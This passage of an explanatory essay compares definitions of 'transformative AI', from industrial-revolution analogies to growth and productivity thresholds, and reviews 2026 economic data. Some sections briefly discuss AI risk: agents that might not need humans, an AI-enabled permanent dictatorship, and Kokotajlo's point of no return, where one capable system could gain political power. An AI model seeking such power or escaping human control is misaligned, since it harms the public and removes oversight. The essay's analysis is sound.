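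In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also from 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their forecast does not assume AI will stop improving. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly, because both benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it. They add that people should not adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or reject it because of a breakthrough.

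This makes the forecast hard to test in the short run. Narayanan and Kapoor expect impressive AI with modest economic effects, but Galor's threshold theory predicts the same for the years before growth takes off.

Their opponents deny that the old speed limits would bind a sufficiently capable AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be able to do things Narayanan and Kapoor rule out. They answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. The disagreement is about how far intelligence can overcome external obstacles. A very capable AI might help a new competitor replace a slow company. It would have more trouble with a law, a shortage of electricity or a clinical trial that takes five years to show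 results.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Narayanan and the researcher Ajeya Cotra narrowed the question further. Narayanan argued that AI products often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside organisations, which takes time. Cotra asked what would happen if better models could learn skills in fields where data is plentiful and apply them in fields where data is scarce. If they could, one important limit on the speed of progress would be much weaker, although firms would still have to reorganise.

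History also gives some support to people who expect AI to move faster. Kishtainy notes that computers raised productivity sooner and by more than steam did in its early decades, which suggests that societies have become better at using new technology. He expects AI's effects to arrive sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict. The argument that AI's effects will be slow because those of steam, electricity and computers were slow rests on three cases, and the delay before productivity rises has shrunk. Someone who distrusts a base rate drawn from two revolutions has reason to be cautious about this argument too.

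Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed, AI could still be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, because his definition sets no deadline for the effects. Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that the full impact would be more or less locked in by 2036, but did not necessarily expect it to have happened by then. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from anything earlier technologies brought.

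That difference in kind may lie in what the machines do by themselves. Steam engines injured and killed people, but they had no goals and could not make plans. Qureshi describes advanced AI as a new population of agents that might not need humans. If that is right, the Industrial Revolution has no counterpart to one of the two dangers that worried Karnofsky most. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this is possible without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. The history of factories has little bearing on this part of their case, which depends on how AI systems behave and how well people contain them.

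### A warning to governments

Pope Leo XIV uses the comparison mainly to call for a response to AI. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name largely because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) addressed the social effects of "the first great industrial revolution", as USCCB's *Pope Leo* (2025) reports. He said the church now faced another industrial revolution and new challenges from AI to "human dignity, justice and labor". His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed on 25 May 2026, and Fortune (2026) describes it as a response to AI modelled on Leo XIII's.

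For this purpose, the timing matters more than the size of the change. Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum* about sixty years after the classic period of industrialisation ended, while his successor is writing near the start of whatever AI will bring. The size hardly matters because workers can suffer badly in a revolution that adds little to national income, as many did in Britain.

The early decades justify the warning. In Kishtainy's account of Britain's weavers, the spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, made yarn cheaper, so people bought more cloth and weavers earned more. Then factory owners mechanised weaving too. By the 1840s Friedrich Engels was describing hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked up to 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. The economic historian Robert Allen found a similar pattern across the economy. Output per worker rose in the early decades, but real wages stagnated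 and began to keep pace only after the mid-nineteenth century.

A chart that covers two centuries makes this look like a brief delay, but for many workers it lasted a lifetime. People remember the Industrial Revolution as a gain because they live after it and have its benefits. Judging a revolution in hindsight can also hide outcomes worse than poverty, including extinction, which would leave no one to look back. Qureshi points out that industrial societies later built nuclear weapons, which their ancestors could not have imagined. On Muehlhauser's charts, even the enormous rise in war-making capacity counts as progress.

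Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI allows for disasters, so the comparison misleads more through what readers associate with the Industrial Revolution than through the definition itself. A reader who hears "as big as the Industrial Revolution" will probably think of longer lives and higher incomes before the poverty and disease of Manchester in the 1840s.

A warning is also of limited use if nobody knows what to do about it. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel asked the audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today. It is not clear that such a person could have done much. An event can be hugely important and still offer little leverage, by which Garfinkel meant a chance to make a lasting and foreseeable improvement to something that could go either way. Garfinkel still supported work on AI risks because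 it offered at least plausible ways to help and very few people were doing it.

Kishtainy is more hopeful about governments, because they now have economic tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century and can learn from earlier revolutions. The two views are compatible, because Garfinkel was asking about effects centuries later, while Kishtainy wants the gains from AI to reach most people. A government in 1820 could have helped the hand-loom weavers without knowing what the world would be like in 2020.

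### Other comparisons

Which comparison people choose affects what they ask governments to do. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, observes that answers to the question of what AI is like already serve to justify proposals for governing it. Four other events suggest quite different futures:

| Comparison | How fast things change | Main danger | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|---|
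| Electricity | Over decades | Accidents and unevenly shared gains | Set safety standards and help people adapt |
| Nuclear weapons | Suddenly, after a clear breakthrough | Deliberate use and arms races | Control materials and negotiate treaties |
| The agricultural revolution | Over centuries or longer | A richer society in which many people live worse | Watch how people live as well as total output |
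| The start of the First World War | Within weeks | Rival states misjudging each other | Keep lines of communication open and avoid automatic escalation |

Social scientists and policymakers usually compare AI to electricity, according to *Engines of power*, a study of how electricity changed armed forces. The comparison suits people who expect AI to spread widely without a sudden break. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, uses the history of such technologies to argue against strict regulation. But electricity never replaced human labour in most fields. If AI did, the two great revolutions would be better comparisons, according to Garfinkel's argument.

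Comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention to sudden danger and to rivalry between states. Narayanan and Kapoor call the weapons an "anti-analogy" in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The first nuclear test showed clearly that the bomb worked and what it could do to a city. But they argue that nobody can tell on the day an AI system is released whether it will transform anything, because its effects depend heavily on where and how people use it. The objection is weaker for the direct test in Karnofsky's Definition 2, because an AI weapon could show its power much as a bomb does.

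Karnofsky also measures transformative AI against the agricultural revolution, though people seldom discuss that comparison. In Hanson's model, farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250, compared with about 140 for industry. Qureshi uses the agricultural revolution to show how strange the consequences of a new technology can be. Farming led to cities, writing and specialised crafts, but also to crowded settlements where disease spread easily, and to wars between organised armies. No hunter-gatherer could have foreseen these benefits or harms. The agricultural revolution is nearly useless for predicting how quickly AI's effects will spread, however, because early farmers had no quick way to pass on what they had learned.

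The First World War is a guide to how a disaster might begin. A general European war broke out about five weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Garfinkel's 2018 talk does not mention 1914, but it lists conditions that also appear in many accounts of that summer: shifts in power between countries, new military technology that might favour attack, and leaders who misread their rivals. He thought AI might create such conditions, but said there was too little research to know how worried to be. The war is a poor benchmark for the size of AI's effects, however, as Muehlhauser's charts showed, and Garfinkel doubted that even a mid-sized war would change the distant future much.

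These comparisons can be combined. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) uses nuclear technology to think about risk, the Industrial Revolution for the scale of the transformation, and computing for what is likely to stay the same. A more radical view is that every comparison misleads, because modern AI is new and nobody yet understands it well enough. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) makes this case with the example of electronic computers, which were named after the people who used to do calculations by hand. Someone in the 1940s who compared the machines to those people could have correctly predicted that their jobs would disappear, but would have missed almost all of the machines' other effects on work.

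## Definitions that grade how broad and how deep the change is

Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Over the next three years, several researchers kept his term but lowered the threshold, made it less precise, or measured something else.

### Looser definitions

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, quotes Karnofsky's wording but defines transformative AI more mildly, as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Dafoe meant this to fall between two existing uses of the term. Some people used it for what he called "revolutionary impacts", changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and others used it for the everyday reorganisation of industries.

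Dafoe thought a broader concept would let researchers learn from the many people who study AI's smaller effects, but could distract them from the largest ones. He also wanted to catch developments that look minor at first, as the first domesticated plants and steam engines would have looked to most people. After Fleming discovered penicillin, for example, it took about ten years for a demonstration to win over a major funder.

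The definition doesn't specify how large a radical change is. Elsewhere Dafoe mentions changes comparable to "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution", which is a wide range. Because the definition uses "or", a radical change in power is enough even if wealth and welfare stay the same. Dafoe put the chance of AI that could have such effects at about 10% within a decade and 25% within two. But he took those figures from a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would beat all humans at all tasks, so they are forecasts of AI's abilities rather than its effects.

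Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, placed AI systems on a spectrum from narrow to superintelligent. AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, is at the narrow end. Transformative AI is somewhere in the middle, perhaps nearer to general intelligence. Because this definition is based on capability, it excludes superintelligence, however large its effect on society might be.

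It also fits badly with the rest of Horowitz's article. He expects narrow AI to affect armed forces most over the next two decades, and thinks the results will depend mainly on how organisations use it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a base for spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. By Horowitz's standard, an AI could upset the balance of power in the same way and still be too narrow to count as transformative.

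In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Dafoe returned to the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, but in weaker terms. Their report on a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Center for the Governance of AI described systems whose "long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution", without specifying how long the long term is or how likely the impacts must be. The survey itself asked for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028, which is little evidence of whether the public expected a new industrial revolution.

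*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts by Ross Gruetzemacher and his colleagues, defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. This definition is easier to check because it sets a number, but it covers only changes that come from replacing human workers. An AI weapon that ended the independence of most countries would not qualify unless AI also replaced humans in that much work.

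### Three levels of change

Gruetzemacher then worked with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, to sort out these uses. They thought definitions like Dafoe's were circular, because "radical changes" needs explaining as much as "transformative" does. Their first attempt, *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), defined two levels of change. Their 2022 version defines three, based on one requirement and two dimensions.

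The requirement is practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Nuclear weapons are an example, because the world now knows how to make and use them. Another is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. Many people think the layout is poor, but so much now depends on it that it is very unlikely to change. A harmful change can fail the requirement if it is reversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems on the grounds that humanity has made much progress against such bias in the past century, so it is to a significant degree reversible.

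Breadth is how many parts of life the change affects. Electricity altered almost all of them, while nuclear technology mostly affected a few, such as warfare and energy supply. Extremity is how large the change is relative to the period in which it happens. The clearest sign of an extreme change is a sharp turn in measures of human well-being like those Muehlhauser charted.

| Level | What the AI must have the potential to cause | Historical model | Possible AI examples |
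|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Better language models, systems that learn to make decisions from stored data |
| Radically transformative AI | The same, but extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that people thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that does most economically relevant tasks or automates much of science |

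Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs in the bottom row of this table, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used the term for the middle row, which requires a much smaller change. When they thought it plausible that transformative AI would arise within the next decade, they meant something like a new electricity. A reader with Karnofsky's definition in mind would take this for a forecast of a new industrial revolution.

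They drew attention to the middle level because many researchers believed that the most radical changes were centuries away or impossible, but could still discuss an AI as important as electricity. The main sign of such an AI would be a widespread rise in productivity. In late 2026 Galor was still trying to explain why AI had not accelerated aggregate productivity growth, so by that sign AI had not clearly reached even the middle level.

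### Problems with the levels

A single scale works only if broader changes are also more extreme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge in a footnote that this may not always hold, and say that for pragmatic reasons they chose examples where it does. But nuclear weapons, their example for the lowest level, are a doubtful choice. In the 2019 version they wrote that nuclear weapons had changed conflict between great powers in a sudden and extreme way. A change that is narrow but extreme doesn't fit on the scale, because an AI's effects have to be broad before it can count as radical.

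They could reply that a very extreme change in one domain tends to spill into others. They concede something like this when they say that AI surveillance might lead to lasting authoritarian rule, and AI weapons to a war between great powers on an unprecedented scale. But if so, a technology's level depends on its indirect effects, which are the hardest to foresee.

The 2019 version also had a third dimension, fundamentality, which is how far a change reaches the basic ways in which people live, work and organise themselves. The later version omits it, which makes the scheme simpler, but a change in how people are able to live can be fundamental without showing up in life expectancy or income.

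Each level requires only the potential for change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone stress "potential" because nobody can be certain in advance what an AI system will bring about. Defining the levels this way lets governments prepare early, but it also makes it hard to refute a claim that a system is transformative. If someone calls language models transformative and life has hardly changed twenty years later, they can answer that the potential was there and society failed to use it. To make a testable claim, a forecaster has to add a probability and a date. Dafoe's "could lead to" and the "may be" in his definition with Zhang have the same weakness.

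Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* avoids the problem by requiring that AI "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". As with Karnofsky's Definition 1, people can apply the label only after the changes have happened. Even then, they may not know a change is irreversible until someone has seriously tried to reverse it.

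Whether a change is irreversible also depends on the tools people have. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level includes AI that reverses trends once thought permanent. Their example is the inequality left by colonialism, which advanced AI might erase or entrench. But if AI can reverse such trends, later AI might also reverse changes that seemed permanent when earlier AI made them.

As the history of steam suggests, no single technology has clearly reached the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply, much as Kishtainy does, that AI may be an exception because it is a method that produces a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robot learning. That answer is reasonable for AI as a whole, but it is less useful to a government deciding about one particular system, which would have no precedent at that level.

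The levels do not have to occur in order. The domestication of plants and the steam engine both began as single technologies and contributed to much larger changes, while nuclear weapons did not directly lead to anything broader. Radically transformative AI could also appear without any smaller transformation beforehand as a warning.

### Going back to capability

LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and recommends asking what a definition is for before choosing one. Forecasters and developers need a definition they can check against the AI system itself, and two popular alternatives to the term "transformative AI" go back to describing capabilities.

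In his 2021 blog post *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky loosened his definition to AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future". He then focused on one kind of AI that he thought could do this, which he called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

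PASTA could be one system or many. Karnofsky imagined some AIs that write papers or design manufacturing processes, others that judge whether the work is original and correct, and "manager" AIs that divide up the tasks. Together they could replace human researchers even if none of them had general intelligence, which is partly why he preferred the term PASTA to AGI.

PASTA resembles the science test in Karnofsky's 2016 definition, but it doesn't require people to credit the resulting technology with a historic transition. Karnofsky instead predicted that the transition would follow. He based this prediction on much the same cycle of innovation that Qureshi later described, with PASTA systems in place of people. Someone who doubts that this cycle would transform society can still agree with others on whether PASTA exists.

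The standard is strict because PASTA would have to do essentially all of every part of research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, but programming is only one part of research.

The other substitute is Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the phrase that Agrawal and colleagues borrowed. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, repeats the full definition he gave in a 2024 essay. The AI must be brilliant, fast and numerous, able to do whatever a person can do at a computer, and able to work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. It needs no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its copies can work separately or together. Amodei thought such AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further.

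None of these conditions is a social effect. Amodei lists the possible effects separately, as questions for a national security adviser who learns that such a country has appeared. The adviser would ask whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could use it, and whether a dictator or a company could use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment or destabilise the world by changing it too quickly. Amodei says some or all of these risks may never materialise. A reader can therefore accept his forecast of the technology but reject his fears about it. That position is harder to express when the definition includes the effects.

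The disadvantage is that a capability is only a proxy for what people care about, and it can become a worse proxy over time. LawAI gives the example of American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which had a threshold that started at 195 million operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. PASTA and the country of geniuses have a different gap, because they leave out any AI that is much less capable but changes the world anyway.

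### One case under every definition

Suppose a government uses AI to read every message, track every face and payment, and break up any opposition before it can organise. Voters, rebels and generals can no longer remove the government. The AI does nothing else, and the economy grows as it did before.

| Definition | Does this AI count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Probably not, for one country | The change has to match the agricultural or industrial revolution |
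| Dafoe | Yes | A radical change in power is enough |
| Horowitz | No | The system is too narrow |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Unclear | How profound the long-term effects might be |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | No | It does not replace humans in half of useful work |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, lowest level | Yes | The change is practically irreversible in one domain |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level | Perhaps | Whether the control reaches most important aspects of life |
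| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, top level | Probably not | Most measures of human progress hardly move |
| Convergence Analysis | Probably | Whether one country's people are "all of society" |
| Karnofsky's PASTA | No | It does no science |
| Amodei's country of geniuses | No | It has one skill |

The direct test of 2016 includes surveillance as an example, but Karnofsky wrote that whether a leap in surveillance would count "would depend on the details". Two obvious details are how many people the government rules and what the country was like before. Muehlhauser measures political freedom by the share of people who live in democracies. If the country was already a dictatorship, the leap would not change that share, even though its people would have lost any chance of changing their government.

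Convergence Analysis gives a similar example of transformative AI, in which a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and maintain an extremely stable regime. The government in the table, however, has not defeated its rivals.

If the same government ruled the whole world, Karnofsky's 2016 definition would probably now include the AI, since the permanent loss of political freedom everywhere is arguably as large a change as industrialisation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level might now include it too, because it would have reversed a two-century spread of democracy that many people had thought permanent. The AI would still not be PASTA or a country of geniuses, and it would still not do half of the world's work. A definition based only on the growth rate would also exclude it, because growth is unchanged.

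## Definitions that set a rate of economic growth

A threshold for economic growth would miss a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, but anyone can check whether growth has reached the threshold using figures that statistical offices already publish. It also needs no fixed list of tasks, unlike Karnofsky's jobs test, which had to specify the tasks of 2016. The year matters because machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800, as Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 draft of a research agenda.

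### From an analogy to a number

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, turned Karnofsky's comparison into a growth rate in a 2020 draft report. By her rough figures, gross world product grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold increase. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that would raise that rate to 20–30% if people used it wherever that was profitable.

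In a 2021 podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described the threshold as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She admitted that the definition is less concrete because it doesn't specify what the software looks like, and said that she and her colleagues had more specific systems in mind when they thought about strategy.

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson took the top of her range and defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. He asked whether it could happen by 2100, to check Cotra's view that transformative AI was likely this century. If economists had strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, her forecast would be doubtful. Davidson found no such grounds and judged explosive growth "plausible but far from certain".

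Doubling times make these rates easier to picture:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the yearly growth rate as a decimal, so 3% is 0.03.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | The world before 1700, in Cotra's figures |
| 1% | 70 years | The world after 1850, in Cotra's figures |
| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the world today |
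| 15% | 5 years | An imagined economy, discussed below |
| 20% | 3.8 years | The bottom of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | The top of Cotra's range, and Davidson's threshold |

Cotra's two descriptions don't quite match, because cutting the doubling time to a tenth requires slightly more than ten times the growth rate. An economy that doubles every two and a half years grows by about 32% a year.

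Doubling times can also describe how suddenly AI's effects arrive. According to AI Impacts, Paul Christiano suggested calling the transition to advanced AI a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff, growth nearly reaches Cotra's threshold before output first doubles within a year.

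Most economists would find any of these rates hard to believe. Income per head in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He gave several reasons not to rely too heavily on the survey. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. The survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century, didn't mention advanced AI as a possible cause of faster growth, and didn't cover outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

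*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) counts a year as explosive growth only if gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Without that rule, a recovery from a disaster could qualify. If a war halved world output and output then grew by 40% in a year, it would still be 30% below its prewar level.

### Output or productivity

In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal doubted that any single indicator would mark a sharp boundary, but they set a threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. Giving the minimum as a range makes it ambiguous, since growth at four times the average would meet the lower figure but not the higher one.

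This threshold can disagree with the other two in both directions. Suppose that total factor productivity has historically grown by 1% a year, so that the threshold is 3–5%. Suppose also that the number of workers stays the same and that capital grows as fast as output. Productivity growth is then whatever capital doesn't account for:

| Growth of output | Capital's share of income | Contribution of capital | Growth of productivity | Cotra's 20–30% | Davidson's 30% | 3–5 times average productivity growth |
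|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | One third | 1.5 points | 3% | Fails | Fails | Just passes |
| 15% | One third | 5 points | 10% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 15% | 95% | 14.25 points | 0.75% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 32% | 95% | 30.4 points | 1.6% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

An economy growing at 15% a year could count as transformed under one definition but not another, and the answer could depend on who receives the income. The economy growing at 32% gets rich mostly by accumulating machines that build more machines, with little improvement in how they build them. This is a plausible picture of explosive growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* predicts that capital's share of income will move towards 100% if AI drives such growth.

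How statisticians classify AI also affects measured productivity growth. One cause Brynjolfsson and his co-authors give for faster productivity growth is that AI makes "cognitive labor significantly more abundant". But total factor productivity is supposed to exclude growth that comes from having more of an input. If statisticians count the computers that run AI workers as capital, much of the effect of those workers may appear as growth in capital rather than productivity, and the definition would not count it.

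### Why ten times?

Multiplying today's 3% growth rate by the same factor as in the Industrial Revolution gives a threshold of 20–30%. Adding the absolute rise instead, which was 0.9 percentage points in Cotra's figures, gives only 3.9%.

The ratio better captures how much faster life changes. At 0.1% a year, an economy barely grows within a lifetime, while at 1% it roughly doubles. The same 0.9-point increase from 3% to 3.9% only shortens the doubling time from 23 years to 18. The ratio also suits the view that growth has been accelerating over the long run. Davidson noted that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern is real, another tenfold increase would continue it.

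The disadvantage is that the ratio depends heavily on the growth rate before 1700, the least certain number in the calculation. If that rate was 0.2%, growth rose fivefold and the threshold falls to 10–15%. A rate of 0.2% is quite possible. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, one reader cites figures in which the world's population alone grew by 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700.

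The ratio depends on the choice of periods as well. DeLong's adjusted figures also give a ratio of about ten, but between growth of 0.4% from 1500 to 1800 and 3.7% in the twentieth century. Comparing Cotra's 0.1% with DeLong's 3.7% would give a 37-fold increase, and a matching acceleration today would mean growth of at least 74% a year.

The productivity threshold has the same problem. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth in England rose from 2% a decade to 5%, only a factor of two and a half, so the Industrial Revolution there would not have met the threshold. Before 1600 productivity did not grow at all, so later growth cannot be expressed as a multiple of growth in that period.

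A growth rate also doesn't specify how long the growth lasts. One year at 30% adds about as much to output as nine years at 3%, which is too little to count as a new industrial revolution. In DeLong's adjusted figures, world output grew about 235-fold between 1800 and 2000. Repeating that growth would take about 21 years at 30%.

All three thresholds compare growth with the past, but it might be fairer to compare it with what would have happened without AI. Davidson considered stagnation highly plausible. Over the past 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per head has grown at a constant rate, and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth slows. If world growth would otherwise have fallen to 1% a year, AI that kept it at 3% would have tripled it without meeting any of the thresholds.

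### AI that people could use but don't

Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". As with Karnofsky's jobs test, a system could therefore qualify even if bans or slow adoption kept the world economy growing at 3%. Cotra's forecast also sets adoption aside. She estimated when it would become affordable to train a model that could cause the acceleration, and used that date as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI.

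Under this definition, ordinary growth figures can no longer show that transformative AI has not arrived. Slow growth might mean that AI falls short, or only that people haven't adopted it. Telling which requires estimating how fast the economy would grow with full adoption, and deciding what counts as profitable. For example, a hospital might save money by letting AI diagnose patients, but only if the law allowed it, and a factory might gain from AI only after an expensive rebuilding. The definition, which began as a way to measure AI's effect, now depends partly on a judgement about its potential, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels do.

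Davidson dropped the condition when he summarised Cotra's definition, and his check on her forecast works only without it. If economists could be sure of 3% growth until 2100, they could rule out AI that actually drives growth to 20–30%, but not AI that could do so if governments didn't hold it back.

### What GDP leaves out

Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind the productivity threshold, had earlier reviewed a draft of Davidson's report. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, he responded to its framing by asking "growth in what?" GDP counts the final goods that people consume and investment in equipment that will eventually produce them. When a company builds a data centre for AI, the building counts as investment. Most of what the AI then uses up, such as electricity and maintenance, counts as intermediate goods, which GDP doesn't count separately. So AI systems might expand enormously while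 human GDP stagnated, or even fell if they drove up the price of energy and other scarce resources that people need. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios.

He compared it to trade between two islands. The people on one island sell oil to the AIs on the other and buy marvellous services in return. The AIs' technology doubles every year, but their services make up only a small part of what people buy, and people pay more and more for energy, so human GDP rises modestly. If the AIs measured their own well-being in the same way, their GDP would nearly double every year.

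The scenario is less convincing for the early years of a boom. New data centres, chip factories and power stations count towards GDP as investment, so building them would raise GDP even if people consumed little more. The objection seems stronger for a later stage, in which AI systems mostly supply one another. The objection also applies to the productivity threshold, because economists calculate total factor productivity from the same measure of output.

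GDP can also miss benefits to people. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argue that it leaves out free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. If a family replaces a paid tutor with a free AI and the child learns just as much, GDP falls. Coyle and Poquiz propose using real-time data and broader measures of welfare.

Errors in measuring growth matter more when the threshold is low. DeLong's adjustment for new goods added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in income per head between 1800 and 2000. An error of that size could determine whether productivity growth passed a threshold of 3%, but it would hardly affect a threshold of 30%. For a 30% boom to go unnoticed, growth statistics would have to leave out far more of the benefits of AI than they did of earlier technologies.

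These definitions can also miss harms, which is a more serious gap. Kokotajlo argues that the most important moment is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI, and that it could come years before growth picks up. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing products, building factories and replacing human workers with AI that costs less than they do, but gaining political power might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves, which could change the balance of power without doing much for the economy.

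Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonisation. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, although growth in world output did not accelerate sharply until about 1850. A reader replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, citing Britain's population, which had grown by 0.39% a year since 1500, compared with 0.14% in the five centuries before. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. But he had claimed only that growth is an unreliable guide to when the point of no return will come, not that this point must come before growth accelerates.

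### Signs in the data so far

The Stanford lab's tracker is meant to spot an economic transformation as it begins. It builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six signs that growth was about to surge and concluded that no surge was near. The lab kept three of his signs and added nine. It dropped his sign of a rising ratio of capital to output because the ratio might rise at first and then fall once each machine produced more.

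For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. They then simulate the range of values they would expect if the indicator had only fluctuated around its 2010 level. A recent value in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one in the next 15% counts as mild evidence. A value in the bottom 20% counts as evidence against it.

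On 1 July 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The grades were:

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; growth of total factor productivity; growth of labour productivity; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |
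| Evidence against | None |

Six of the twelve indicators showed signs of change. That is more than expected by chance, since about one in five should reach at least the mild grade when nothing has happened. But the two that showed strong signs had already been rising for years and continued to rise. The method deliberately counts a continuing rise as evidence, because it compares today's values with those of 2010. The three indicators closest to the thresholds, growth in output and in the two kinds of productivity, were all neutral.

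American labour productivity (output per hour of work) has caused more argument. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, describes the dispute as of February. The government had just revised the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 down to 181,000, even though the economy had grown at a healthy pace. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, calculated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He thought firms' early investments in AI were starting to raise productivity, but wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no such sign and wrote in a note that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

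Brynjolfsson's own lab graded labour productivity as neutral in July, which does not necessarily contradict him. Productivity also grew quickly around the turn of the century, so one good year falls within the lab's normal range.

Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have started it. Syverson (2026) points out that it began when investment in AI was still very small relative to the economy. The timing fits better with a rise in new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. But by 2025, spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to stand out in national statistics. Syverson thinks AI could be contributing now, which becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

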